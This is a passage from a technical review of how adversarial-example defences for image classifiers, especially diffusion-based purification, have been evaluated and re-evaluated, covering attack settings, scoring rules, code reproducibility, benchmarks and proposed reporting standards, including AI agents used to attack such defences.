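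With 100 attack steps, 20 random draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw, attacking one image still takes 200,000 forward denoising steps, and as many again to recompute them. Du and colleagues needed 18 minutes per image and about nine days per experiment. When they reran the adjoint method, which is an approximation, it took longer, at 23 minutes per image.

### From 71% to 42%

Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) made the first large correction. Their attack, PGD with EOT, computes gradients through a purification process with fewer denoising steps. Kang, Song and Li's DiffAttack, from the same year, adds a loss that pushes the intermediate denoised images away from the noised images at the same steps. *ADBM* (2024) proposed a new purifier but first retested DiffPure with an attack based on these earlier ones.

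| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Gradients | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint method | 70.64% or 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Shortened purification | 51.13% |
| DiffAttack, 2023 | Adjoint method with an extra loss | 46.88% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | A combination of earlier techniques | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact | 41.76% |

(The two original figures come from different papers that quote Nie and colleagues, and probably belong to two different classifiers.)

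Du and colleagues attacked 510 images with a budget of 8/255, using 100 steps of PGD and 20 draws per step. With 510 images, the 95% interval around 41.76% is about ±4.3 points, so the differences between the last three rows of the table may be due to chance. The 20-point fall in 2023 is much too large to be due to chance.

When Du and colleagues reran that attack on their own 510 images, they got 50.59%, similar to Lee and Kim's figure. Exact gradients lowered accuracy by a further 9 points. The comparison is imperfect because the shortened purification also had lower accuracy on unattacked images, 87% instead of 93%.

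When Du and colleagues reran the adjoint attack, they measured 88–92% accuracy and could not reproduce the published 70.64%. They take this as a sign that the attack was weak, which it surely was, but that does not fully explain a gap of about 20 points. The original test may have counted an image as broken after a single unlucky purification, as AutoAttack does, or the rerun may have used the attack badly. The rerun's sample was also small. Du and colleagues report using 100 images, but their accuracies of 88.33%, 91.67% and 93.33% are impossible with 100 images and fit 60, a number they used in another experiment.

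On ImageNet, Du and colleagues ran 50 attack steps on 100 images with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy fell from the original 40.93% to 22% with the ResNet-50, and from 44.39% to 34% with a wider network. The margins of error are wide, at about ±8 and ±9 points, but the first drop is clearly larger than sampling error would explain.

DiffBreak, an attack that Kassis, Hengartner and Yu published in 2024, is harder to place in this sequence. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, describes it as limiting LPIPS, a measure of how much two images differ in a neural network's features, instead of the largest change to any pixel. Accuracy under that limit isn't comparable with accuracy at 8/255. Wang and colleagues ran DiffBreak on a small substitute purifier and tested the resulting images on DiffPure, which misclassified 53.0% of them. Plain PGD with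 EOT, at the same LPIPS distance, caused errors on 63.6%.

### Purification runs, candidates and iterates

The gradient matters more than any other setting. On the same purifier, accuracy was 86.08% under BPDA with 20 draws per step and 41.76% under an attack with exact gradients. But two evaluators with equally good gradients can still report different figures for the same defence.

Du and colleagues saved the finished adversarial images and scored them separately, which let them vary the scoring without repeating nine days of attacks. They compared one purification run per image with 50 runs, averaging the classifier's outputs over the runs before choosing a label. All results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

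| Purifier and attack | One run | 50 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure, no attack | 88.82% | 93.33% |
| DiffPure, BPDA | 80.39% | 86.08% |
| DiffPure, DiffAttack | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| DiffPure, exact gradients | 43.53% | 41.76% |
| Diffusion model with discrete steps, exact gradients | 41.56% | 35.48% |

Taking the majority label over more runs raises the defence's measured accuracy against weak attacks and lowers it against strong ones. Suppose the system labels image $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$ on each run. Accuracy with one run is the average of the $p_i$, while accuracy with many runs is roughly the share of images with $p_i > 1/2$. If a weak attack leaves 60% of images at $p_i = 0.8$ and the rest at 0.2, accuracy is 56% with one run and 60% with many. If a stronger attack leaves only 40% of images at 0.8 and the rest at 0.2, accuracy is 44% with one run and 40% with many.

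Du and colleagues treat the averaged system as the true classifier and a single run as a noisy estimate of it. Averaging makes measurement easier because it removes nearly all the randomness. However, purifying each image 50 times is a different defence, with better clean accuracy and 50 times the computation. The published clean accuracy of 89.02% matches a single run, so 43.53% is the relevant figure for someone who deploys DiffPure as published.

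In three trials on the same 60 images, accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58% with one run, and 55%, 57% and 58% with 50 runs. Averaging over 50 runs therefore narrowed the range from 10 percentage points to 3. The choice of images made a larger difference, as the same kind of attack left about 57% accuracy on those 60 images and 42% on the full 510.

The number of adversarial candidates is another setting. An attack that takes 100 steps produces 100 altered images, and an evaluator who tests each one and counts any error will count some chance errors as successful attacks. Du and colleagues warn about this effect without varying the number of candidates, but *Keep It Real*, by Räber, Aczel and colleagues, gives an idea of its size. They attacked a weakened version of Lee and Kim's purifier, with nine diffusion steps, on 64 images that it had classified correctly. They ran 100 steps of PGD with EOT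 at 8/255 and scored the images after every step.

| Scoring rule | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Average over steps 50 to 100 | 28.1% |
| Lowest accuracy at any step | 21.9% |
| Images never misclassified at any step | 14.1% |

The same attack thus gives 28% or 14%, depending on the rule. Räber and colleagues multiply the 28.1% by the purifier's clean accuracy of 70.7% to get 19.9% for all images. (Sixty-four images is very few, but the test took two large graphics processors two days.)

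DiffAttack reported 46.88% accuracy under attack for DiffPure, but it seems to have used a scoring rule that favoured the attack. Du and colleagues rescored the attack's saved images and got 55.49% with one run and 61.57% with 50. Some of that difference may be chance, because the published percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a sample of 64 images. For another purifier, DiffAttack reported 54.69% accuracy under attack and 100% on clean images. The 100% suggests that the test excluded images the defence already misclassified without an attack, which raises the accuracy under attack.

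The last setting is which altered image the attack returns. Du and colleagues' PGD returns the last one, and their version of APGD returns the one with the highest loss. The results were 41.76% and 42.75% for DiffPure and within 0.2 percentage points of each other for the other diffusion purifier, so this choice barely matters once the attack has converged. Returning the first image that fools the classifier is riskier, for the same reason as AutoAttack's early stopping. In an example that Du and colleagues plot, the loss was much lower for that image than for later ones.

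### When the exact gradient is useless

Du and colleagues' most dramatic result is for a purifier that uses an energy-based model, a network $U$ that assigns low values to realistic images. The purifier moves the image downhill, with some noise, 1,500 times:

$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x^{(k)}) + \eta z_k$$

The defence kept 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the original test, which used BPDA and EOT, but only 6.08% when tested with exact gradients. Hill, who led the work on the original defence, also co-wrote MEFA, so he had no obvious motive to make the defence look bad.

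However, the two figures belong to different networks. To differentiate one step, an attacker needs its Jacobian, $I - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2 U$. The original network was built from straight-line segments, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The step's Jacobian is therefore the identity matrix, and the exact gradient is the same as the simplest form of BPDA. Du and colleagues trained a smooth version of the network to get a useful gradient. On that version, BPDA left 49.8% and exact gradients left 6.08%, which is a fair comparison because both figures come from the same network. The original is very likely about as weak, and replaying adversarial images from the smooth version on it would test this directly.

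Hyperprior, a compression autoencoder tested in *Keep It Real*, is an even clearer case. After 400 steps of PGD at 8/255 with exact gradients, accuracy on ImageNet was 79.18%, about the same as on clean images. With random noise in place of the gradients, it was 78.74%. When Räber and colleagues trained a separate network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradients, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

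Imitation networks gave the weakest attack on the Barrage of Random Transforms, and exact gradients gave the strongest. For Hyperprior, the order is reversed. MEFA's conclusion that exact gradients are "essential" is right for DiffPure, but an evaluator who used only exact gradients would have called Hyperprior almost perfectly robust.

### Whether realistic images resist attack

Räber and colleagues suspected that some compression models are harder to attack than others because their output is more realistic. Realism is high when the rebuilt images as a group have nearly the same distribution as natural images. A model that only minimises average error tends to blur the leaves on a tree, while a realistic model generates plausible leaves that may differ from those in the photograph.

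Some models have a setting that changes realism and little else. The table gives results for one such model, CRDR, placed in front of a ResNet-50 and tested on 5,000 ImageNet images. Clean accuracy rises from 46.14% at low realism to 62.02% at high realism.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
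| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

The realistic version is more accurate than the other version under attacks of every length. Its better clean accuracy explains only part of this advantage, because at 4/255 and 400 steps it also keeps a larger share of that accuracy (31%, against 17% for the other version). However, most of the main results in *Keep It Real* come from attacks of only 10 steps, and at 8/255 a longer attack removes nearly three quarters of the accuracy that the realistic version keeps under the shorter one.

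In their abstract, Räber and colleagues attribute the remaining robustness to realism and not to gradient masking, and they have decent evidence for this. The attack succeeds almost completely at 16/255, so the gradients can't be useless. The loss surface they plotted around attacked images was also no rougher at high realism (standard deviation 0.3156) than at low realism (0.3343). Both surfaces were about six times rougher than the bare classifier's, though, so both versions probably mask gradients to some extent, as Räber and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix.

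One piece of evidence for gradient masking seems to result from a difference in the number of attack steps. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, a 100-step attack through an imitation network left 7.98% accuracy, while a 10-step attack with exact gradients left 13.93%. Räber and colleagues read this as a sign that the exact gradients had deteriorated. In the longer tests, however, a 100-step attack with exact gradients left 2.54%.

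The clearest masking came from compressing an image repeatedly, which the same group had recommended in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*. With 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy under attack was 67.92% when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% when the attacker computed them through only one. A single round of JPEG kept 5.50% accuracy against the same attack, so the other 49 rounds had added almost no robustness and had mainly made the gradients less useful to the attacker. The group deserves credit for testing its own claim.

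Realism therefore seems to be a real but modest advantage. Räber and colleagues left out diffusion-based compression models, which produce the most realistic images, because attacking them takes too much computation. DiffPure also produces realistic images, and its results give some reason to doubt that these models would withstand attack.

### BPDA and substitute purifiers

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that BPDA assumes a purifier brings adversarial examples close to clean data. Wang and colleagues compared several purifiers' outputs with their inputs on clean images. Simple filters and JPEG left the images nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers noticeably altered their structure. The identity function is therefore a poor substitute for diffusion purifiers, as it was for Sabre's filter.

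The attack experiment used 500 images from an ImageNet-compatible set, a perturbation budget of 4/255, 40 steps and five draws per step. The attacker did not use the target purifier, and instead generated all the adversarial images with a substitute, a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, which made its gradients easy to compute. The table gives the share of images that the defended classifier misclassified.

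| Target purifier | No attack | BPDA with EOT | Gradients through the substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging filter | 13.0% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 48.6% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

The last four are diffusion purifiers. BPDA did badly against DiffPure and ContrastDiff, as expected, but it beat SSNI more often than it beat JPEG, so distance from the identity can't be the whole explanation. Since the images came from a substitute, the table also measures how well attacks transfer, which isn't the same as how well BPDA works on the target directly. Du and colleagues tested BPDA directly on DiffPure, and it failed there too.

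(Wang and colleagues write that they kept only images that every system had classified correctly. An averaging filter always gives the same output, so it couldn't then have got 13% of them wrong. They probably selected images using the bare classifier, and the attack figures include a few points of ordinary error.)

The attack using the substitute took 2.3 minutes per image and fooled DiffPure on most images without access to it. This undermines the argument that diffusion purifiers are safe because attacking them takes too long.

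Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, report that purification succeeded in a setting where the roles are reversed. Some photographers and artists add faint perturbations to their pictures to stop AI systems from editing them, and someone who wants to edit the pictures uses a purifier to remove this protection. Zhao and colleagues tested a purifier built on a large image-editing model against six such protections, each with a budget of 16/255. They compared the edits with edits of the unprotected originals, using a similarity score in decibels. For a protection called AdvPaint, purification raised the score from 13.83 to 19.35. Purifying an unprotected picture gave 19.58, so almost none of the protection remained.

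The main experiments used protections optimised against an editing model, with no gradients through the purifier, so this is a static test. That is more defensible here than in most of the cases above, because the owner has to publish the picture before knowing what anyone will do to it, though the owner can still guess. MetaCloak-JPEG already optimises its protections to survive JPEG, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that perturbations made for one diffusion purifier often survive others. Whether they would survive an editor with a very different architecture and 12 billion parameters is an open question. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to have built the strongest adaptive test, and their results provide little evidence about how well a protection designed to survive purifiers would work.

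### What is left, compared with adversarial training

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy under attack is 42%, somewhat below the 47% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, a method five years older, at almost the same perturbation budget. DiffPure does have high clean accuracy, 93% with 50 runs, and it doesn't require retraining the classifier.

Adversarial training has a clearer lead on ImageNet. At 4/255, Räber and colleagues list an older adversarially trained network with 33.20% accuracy under attack and 62.42% on clean images. DiffPure with a ResNet-50 kept 22% against exact gradients, and CRDR at high realism kept 19%. Eleven of the best recent robust networks kept between 58% and 71% under Räber and colleagues' PGD attack. Those networks are mostly larger and may not have faced attacks as long as 400 steps, but neither difference is likely to explain a gap of 35 points or more.

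Combining the two approaches made results worse, as it had with thermometer encoding and ME-Net. When Räber and colleagues placed CRDR in front of each of the eleven networks, accuracy at 4/255 fell by 4 to 6 points. They suggest that compression discards details that a robust network has learned to use.

Purification does better against smaller perturbations. With an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, DiffPure kept 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one run and 78% with 50 runs. This test is much easier because a perturbation that uses the whole $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 has an $L_2$ length of about 1.7.

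A diffusion purifier's protection also depends on its training images. Du and colleagues trained a purifier on different image collections and tested it on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attacks that used exact gradients was 35% when the purifier was trained on CIFAR-10 and 38% when it was trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With a purifier trained on photographs of food, the classifier still labelled 83% of clean images correctly, but only 8% under attack. Someone who uses a ready-made purifier on their own images could therefore see good clean accuracy but have almost no protection.

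## Code release, checking and reporting standards

Outsiders never had BaRT's full code, and Sabre's code changed several times while Carlini was attacking it. A more basic problem is that most published defences are hard to run at all.

### How many defences run

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) made the largest count so far while looking for defences on which to test AI agents. They started from nearly all of the 612,495 papers uploaded to the preprint server arXiv in ten years and narrowed them down in stages.

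| Filter | What it removed | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A simple statistical text classifier | Papers on other subjects | Just over 10,000 papers |
| GPT-4o, a language model, shown a few examples | Papers that didn't seem to be about defences | 1,652 papers, including many false positives |
| A search for links to code, then selection by hand | Papers without code, papers that weren't defences, and near-duplicates | 211 papers |
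| A few hours of trying to run each one | Code that the team couldn't get working | 46 papers, from 40 repositories |

It is tempting to read this as "only 40 of 211 defences reproduce", but that compares repositories with papers. The like-for-like figure is 46 of 211, or 22%. (The benchmark has 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and others have more than one version of the code.)

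Most of the failures among the other 78% came from obsolete libraries or missing instructions, and the team says explicitly that it isn't claiming those papers are wrong. More would probably have run if the team had spent a few days on each paper instead of a few hours. The 211 papers are not a random sample, because the team deliberately dropped most of the dozens of variants of adversarial training. Nobody knows whether those run more or less often than the rest.

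The figure could also be too high, because code can run without reproducing the published result. The benchmark lists a clean accuracy of 8.9% for DISCO, a purification defence from 2022. Either that setup was faulty or the number is a misprint. There is no separate count for input transformations, though the 46 papers include feature squeezing, thermometer encoding, Mixup Inference, Sabre and BaRT. The BaRT code must be someone's reimplementation.

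Moulton and colleagues show how much work can go into a failed attempt to rerun code. The toolkit they tried to rerun came with a list of library versions, which is clearly useful but was not enough here. Some of those versions were no longer available. The code needed TensorFlow 1, which requires Python 3.7 or older, and current operating systems no longer supply those Python versions. The software couldn't use their new graphics card, so they found an older computer with the same model of card as the original study. One run then tried to allocate 18.5 GB of memory on a card that had 8 GB. In the end, 16 tests ran, more or less.

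Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) did compare results with published values in *Landseer*, which examined 35 defences, including watermarks and privacy protections as well as defences against adversarial examples. Eleven had no public code, and the team excluded four more because they used tabular data instead of images. Of the remaining 20, 14 worked and six had bugs that the team couldn't fix. Where old code needed updating, the team changed as little as possible, reran the original experiment and accepted a deviation of up to 3%, which they consider typical of variation between runs.

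The success rate is 70% of the 20 image defences with official code, or 40% of all 35. Sharma and colleagues compare the 40% with a replication rate of about 20%, which they attribute to a 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues of machine learning papers at leading security conferences. The two studies covered different papers, and such rates depend heavily on whether papers without code count as failures. They also depend on whose code counts. *Landseer* lists defensive distillation, a well-known defence from 2015, as having no public code, while the *AutoAdvExBench* team found a version and ran it.

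Passing a check like *Landseer*'s is little evidence of robustness. For example, MagNet, a 2017 defence that passes the input through an autoencoder, took very little work to add to *Landseer*. In *AutoAdvExBench*, five of the six AI systems tested cut the accuracy of a MagNet implementation from 71% to under 1%. The two projects may have used different versions or data, but their results don't conflict, because *Landseer* checked whether the defence still gave its old figures, while *AutoAdvExBench* tested whether it could withstand a new attack.

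Sharma and colleagues also report in *Landseer* that adding MagNet to an adversarially trained network improved robustness by more than 5%. In the earlier cases, thermometer encoding, ME-Net and the compression model CRDR all made such networks worse. They describe the *Landseer* measure as accuracy on a dataset of adversarial examples, which suggests a static test. If so, an adaptive attack might well reverse the result.

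### The 2019 guidelines and the failures behind them

The guidelines by Carlini and colleagues are still the most detailed for testing a defence. Each one is there because it would have exposed a flaw in several defences that had already failed.

They ask authors to release the code and trained weights for the model they tested, along with an installation guide that covers every dependency. They regard the source code as the definitive description of a defence, since an eight-page conference paper can rarely hold every detail. They also want one command that classifies a single image with the full defence, because developers usually write code to run a whole evaluation quickly, and an outsider can find it very hard to extract the defence from that code.

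To check that an attack hasn't stopped too early, evaluators should double the number of steps and confirm that it doesn't succeed more often. Under the guidelines, limited computing power doesn't justify using too few steps, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, and in one case researchers needed a million.

Doubling can mislead, though, because a flat curve shows only that one particular attack has stopped improving. It would have misled with the usual attack on Sitawarin and colleagues' tuned barrage of random transformations. For random defences, the guidelines add a more revealing check, in which the evaluator fixes the randomness at a single draw and attacks that. If the attack still fails, something is wrong with the attack. Once it works, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually.

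Another group of checks uses budgets far larger than any realistic one. Evaluators should plot accuracy against the budget, increasing the budget until accuracy reaches zero. A curve that levels off above zero means the attack is broken, as it was in the original test of Defense-GAN.

The guidelines also call for ablations, which are tests with parts of the system removed. A defence often combines changes meant to add robustness with others that repair side effects. If the system still looks robust after the evaluator removes all the changes meant to add robustness, the attack is failing for some unrelated reason. Ablations also show how much each part contributes. With Mixup Inference, for example, nearly all the robustness came from the base network.

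Carlini and colleagues warn against using their checklist mechanically. A useless defence could pass every item, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, didn't satisfy all of them.

### Why RobustBench excludes most of this family

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public leaderboard whose maintainers test models themselves with AutoAttack instead of relying on each developer's evaluation. To keep the results reliable, they accept only models that meet three conditions. The last column below shows how those conditions apply to defences from earlier sections.

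| Condition | Reason | Transformations that fail it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients are generally not zero | Gradient attacks fail, and BPDA has to be fitted to each defence | Bit-depth reduction, JPEG, thermometer encoding |
| The same input always gives the same output | EOT isn't always enough, and robust accuracy itself needs another definition | Random cropping, resizing and padding, BaRT, ME-Net, DiffPure |
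| No optimisation runs during classification | Gradients are very hard or expensive to compute | Total variation minimisation, PixelDefend, Defense-GAN |

A fixed blur or a deterministic autoencoder would meet the conditions, but almost every defence covered so far fails at least one. Croce and colleagues argue that the excluded kinds of defence often make attacks harder to run without adding much robustness. They accept that the conditions may bias the leaderboard, and promise to relax them if someone develops a reliable standard test.

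Later evidence supports their caution. AutoAttack greatly overestimated the robustness of the tuned barrage and the multi-resolution defence, so a leaderboard that accepted such models would have ranked some of them far too high.

Still, the exclusion means that input transformations mostly go without the updates and checks that eligible models receive. For eligible models, Croce and colleagues publish the lowest accuracy that any evaluation has found, including evaluations that use attacks submitted by other people. Their software also flags results that look unreliable. After one such warning, they reran one of AutoAttack's components with 30 random starts instead of one, and the model's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. Anyone who wants the current figure for DiffPure has to find the latest attack paper, and a purifier's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence for or against its effectiveness.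 RobustML, an older website, was meant to collect claims and re-evaluations for all kinds of defences, but according to Croce and colleagues it receives too few submissions to give an up-to-date picture.

### Who has to prove what

Carlini and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a defence. A claim of robustness is a claim that no attack works, and without a mathematical proof, the only support for it is a determined but unsuccessful attempt to break the defence. They call an evaluation without such an attempt "fundamentally flawed". Carlini and Wagner once tested defences against attackers who didn't know about them, solely to show that some defences failed even then. They now regret not making that purpose clear and ask people not to cite the paper as support for this kind of test.

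Other researchers consider a narrower claim legitimate if the paper labels it clearly. Ran and Zhao marked their tests of JPEG and blur as "non-adaptive" and claimed no more than that. *FlowPure* makes the related point that real attackers often have less access than white-box tests give them.

Under the guidelines, a paper may limit the attacker's budget and access, and an attack outside those limits is useful research but doesn't break the defence. They require the paper to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, except for secrets that are easy to replace if they leak and that attackers can't work out by querying the system.

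The fresh draws of a random defence meet both of the guidelines' conditions for a secret, but the choice of transformation meets neither very well. A defender who switches from JPEG to blur may have to retrain the classifier, and an attacker who can submit images could probably learn a good deal about the filter from the classifier's outputs.

A labelled static result is still scientific, because others can refute it with a stronger static attack, such as one with a larger confidence margin. It may be enough for a paper if the defence is a side experiment. It also suits cases where the attacker has to act first, as artists do when they publish protected pictures.

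The stricter rule seems better for a paper whose main contribution is a defence. Its authors already have working code and trained weights, which outsiders may spend weeks trying to recreate. Few defences are ever tested again, so if the first paper leaves out the adaptive attack, probably no one will run it.

The rule is harder to apply than it looks, however, because it isn't enough to check that a paper contains an adaptive attack. The ME-Net and Sabre papers both had one. It is more useful to ask whether the same attack succeeded against a deliberately weakened version of the defence. Under the more permissive rule, a reviewer mainly has to check that the paper uses the same label throughout. Guo and colleagues' paper would have needed changes because it ran gray-box tests but drew a conclusion about white-box attackers. The reviewer should also ask who the uninformed attacker is supposed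 to be.

The two positions also lead to different corrections. A figure that came from a coding error needs correcting on either view. If the figure reproduces but a better attack has since lowered it, then under the guidelines the old value is wrong and later papers should cite the new one. In practice, a prominent link from the old paper to the re-evaluation would mostly achieve this. On the permissive view, a gray-box figure remains valid after an informed attack, and the authors need to correct only the sentences that claimed more. For example, Guo and colleagues could leave their tables as they are but would need to correct their remark about the white-box setting.

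Under the guidelines, attackers should also publish their code and test any new attack on models known to be weak. Testing on weak models wouldn't have caught the oversized perturbations in the first attack on the multi-resolution defence, but publishing the code with the claim would have given others a chance to find the bug sooner.

### Re-evaluation by AI agents

If re-evaluations are scarce because they take experts so long, automating them makes sense. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an AI agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images whose changes stay within a fixed limit, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. Besides the 51 real implementations, the benchmark has 24 exercises from a self-study course, whose creators rewrote published defences to make them easy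 to analyse.

| System | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two rows come from the original paper of March 2025, and the last two from the version of *AutoAdvExBench* published at ICML later that year. The original paper is inconsistent about the 13%: it gives 6 of 51 defences in the text but 9 in the caption of its results chart. All these models are now old, and current ones would presumably do better.

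The agents struggled with the same things that stop people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences into a form that takes an image and returns a prediction, and failed on the other 20 before computing any gradients. It obtained usable gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. The original agents broke none of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, because they kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. On some randomised defences, the agent had a correct solution but didn't recognise it because the outputs didn't match exactly.

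A successful attack by an agent is strong evidence because anyone can measure the altered images and classify them again. The team has also put a log of each attack online, in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*. But the team warns against treating a success as a definitive break of the published defence, because the version attacked may have been simplified or had poor settings. Some attacks may also have been in the models' training data, although giving an agent the earlier attack paper didn't help it much.

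A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust. The best agent in the original paper reduced the multi-resolution defence's accuracy to 84%, but Zhang and colleagues' attack reduced it to 10.9%. The benchmark also includes three versions of Sabre. Agents reduced the first to 3% accuracy and the third to 19%, but the best attack on the second left its accuracy at 99%. If the numbering follows the public releases, the second is the version that Carlini broke by wrapping a single line of code in BPDA.

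An agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the original tests, so authors can afford to run one before they submit a paper. *Claudini* (2026), which concerns attacks on language models, argues that any new defence should at least survive automated attack search. That seems reasonable for image defences too, provided nobody treats survival as proof of robustness. It would also give authors a reason to write code that others can run, since an agent can't test a defence if it can't load the model.

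### What a paper on an input transformation should report

The list below is inferred from the cases in this and earlier sections. No conference or standards body has adopted it, and it partly overlaps with the 2019 guidelines.

- Authors should state the exact version of every library, of Python and of the graphics software, along with the hardware and the memory required. They should also archive a container image, a file that bundles the program with the software it needs, because old versions disappear. Moulton and colleagues recommend containers too, though not as a replacement for written documentation.
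- For every setting of the transformation that they tried, authors should give clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on the same images, and tune the attack again at each setting. They should explain how they chose the main setting and test it on images that played no part in the choice. Otherwise a reader can't tell a good defence from the luckiest of 300 combinations.
- A random defence needs three separate counts of random draws: those the attack averages at each step, those the defence averages for each prediction, and those the evaluator uses for scoring. The paper should also say how it handles seeds, and whether one wrong answer makes an image count as broken. That last choice alone changed the tuned barrage's score under AutoAttack by about 8 points.
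- To show that the attack has converged, authors should plot accuracy against the number of steps and, separately, against the number of draws. They should also compute the gradients in more than one way. Exact gradients were by far the best choice against DiffPure and useless against the compression model Hyperprior, and a plot for only one kind of gradient would have looked settled in either case.
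- Authors should save the finished adversarial images and the result for each one. A thousand CIFAR-10 images take up about 12 MB at 32 bits per value, so storage is no obstacle. Anyone could then check the perturbation budget in seconds, and rescore a random defence under other rules without repeating days of attacks.
- The code and weights that produced the tables should stay frozen under a permanent identifier. If the authors fix a bug or add a component, they should release it as a new version with its own results. This matters most of all, because outsiders with the original program can work out nearly everything else on the list for themselves.
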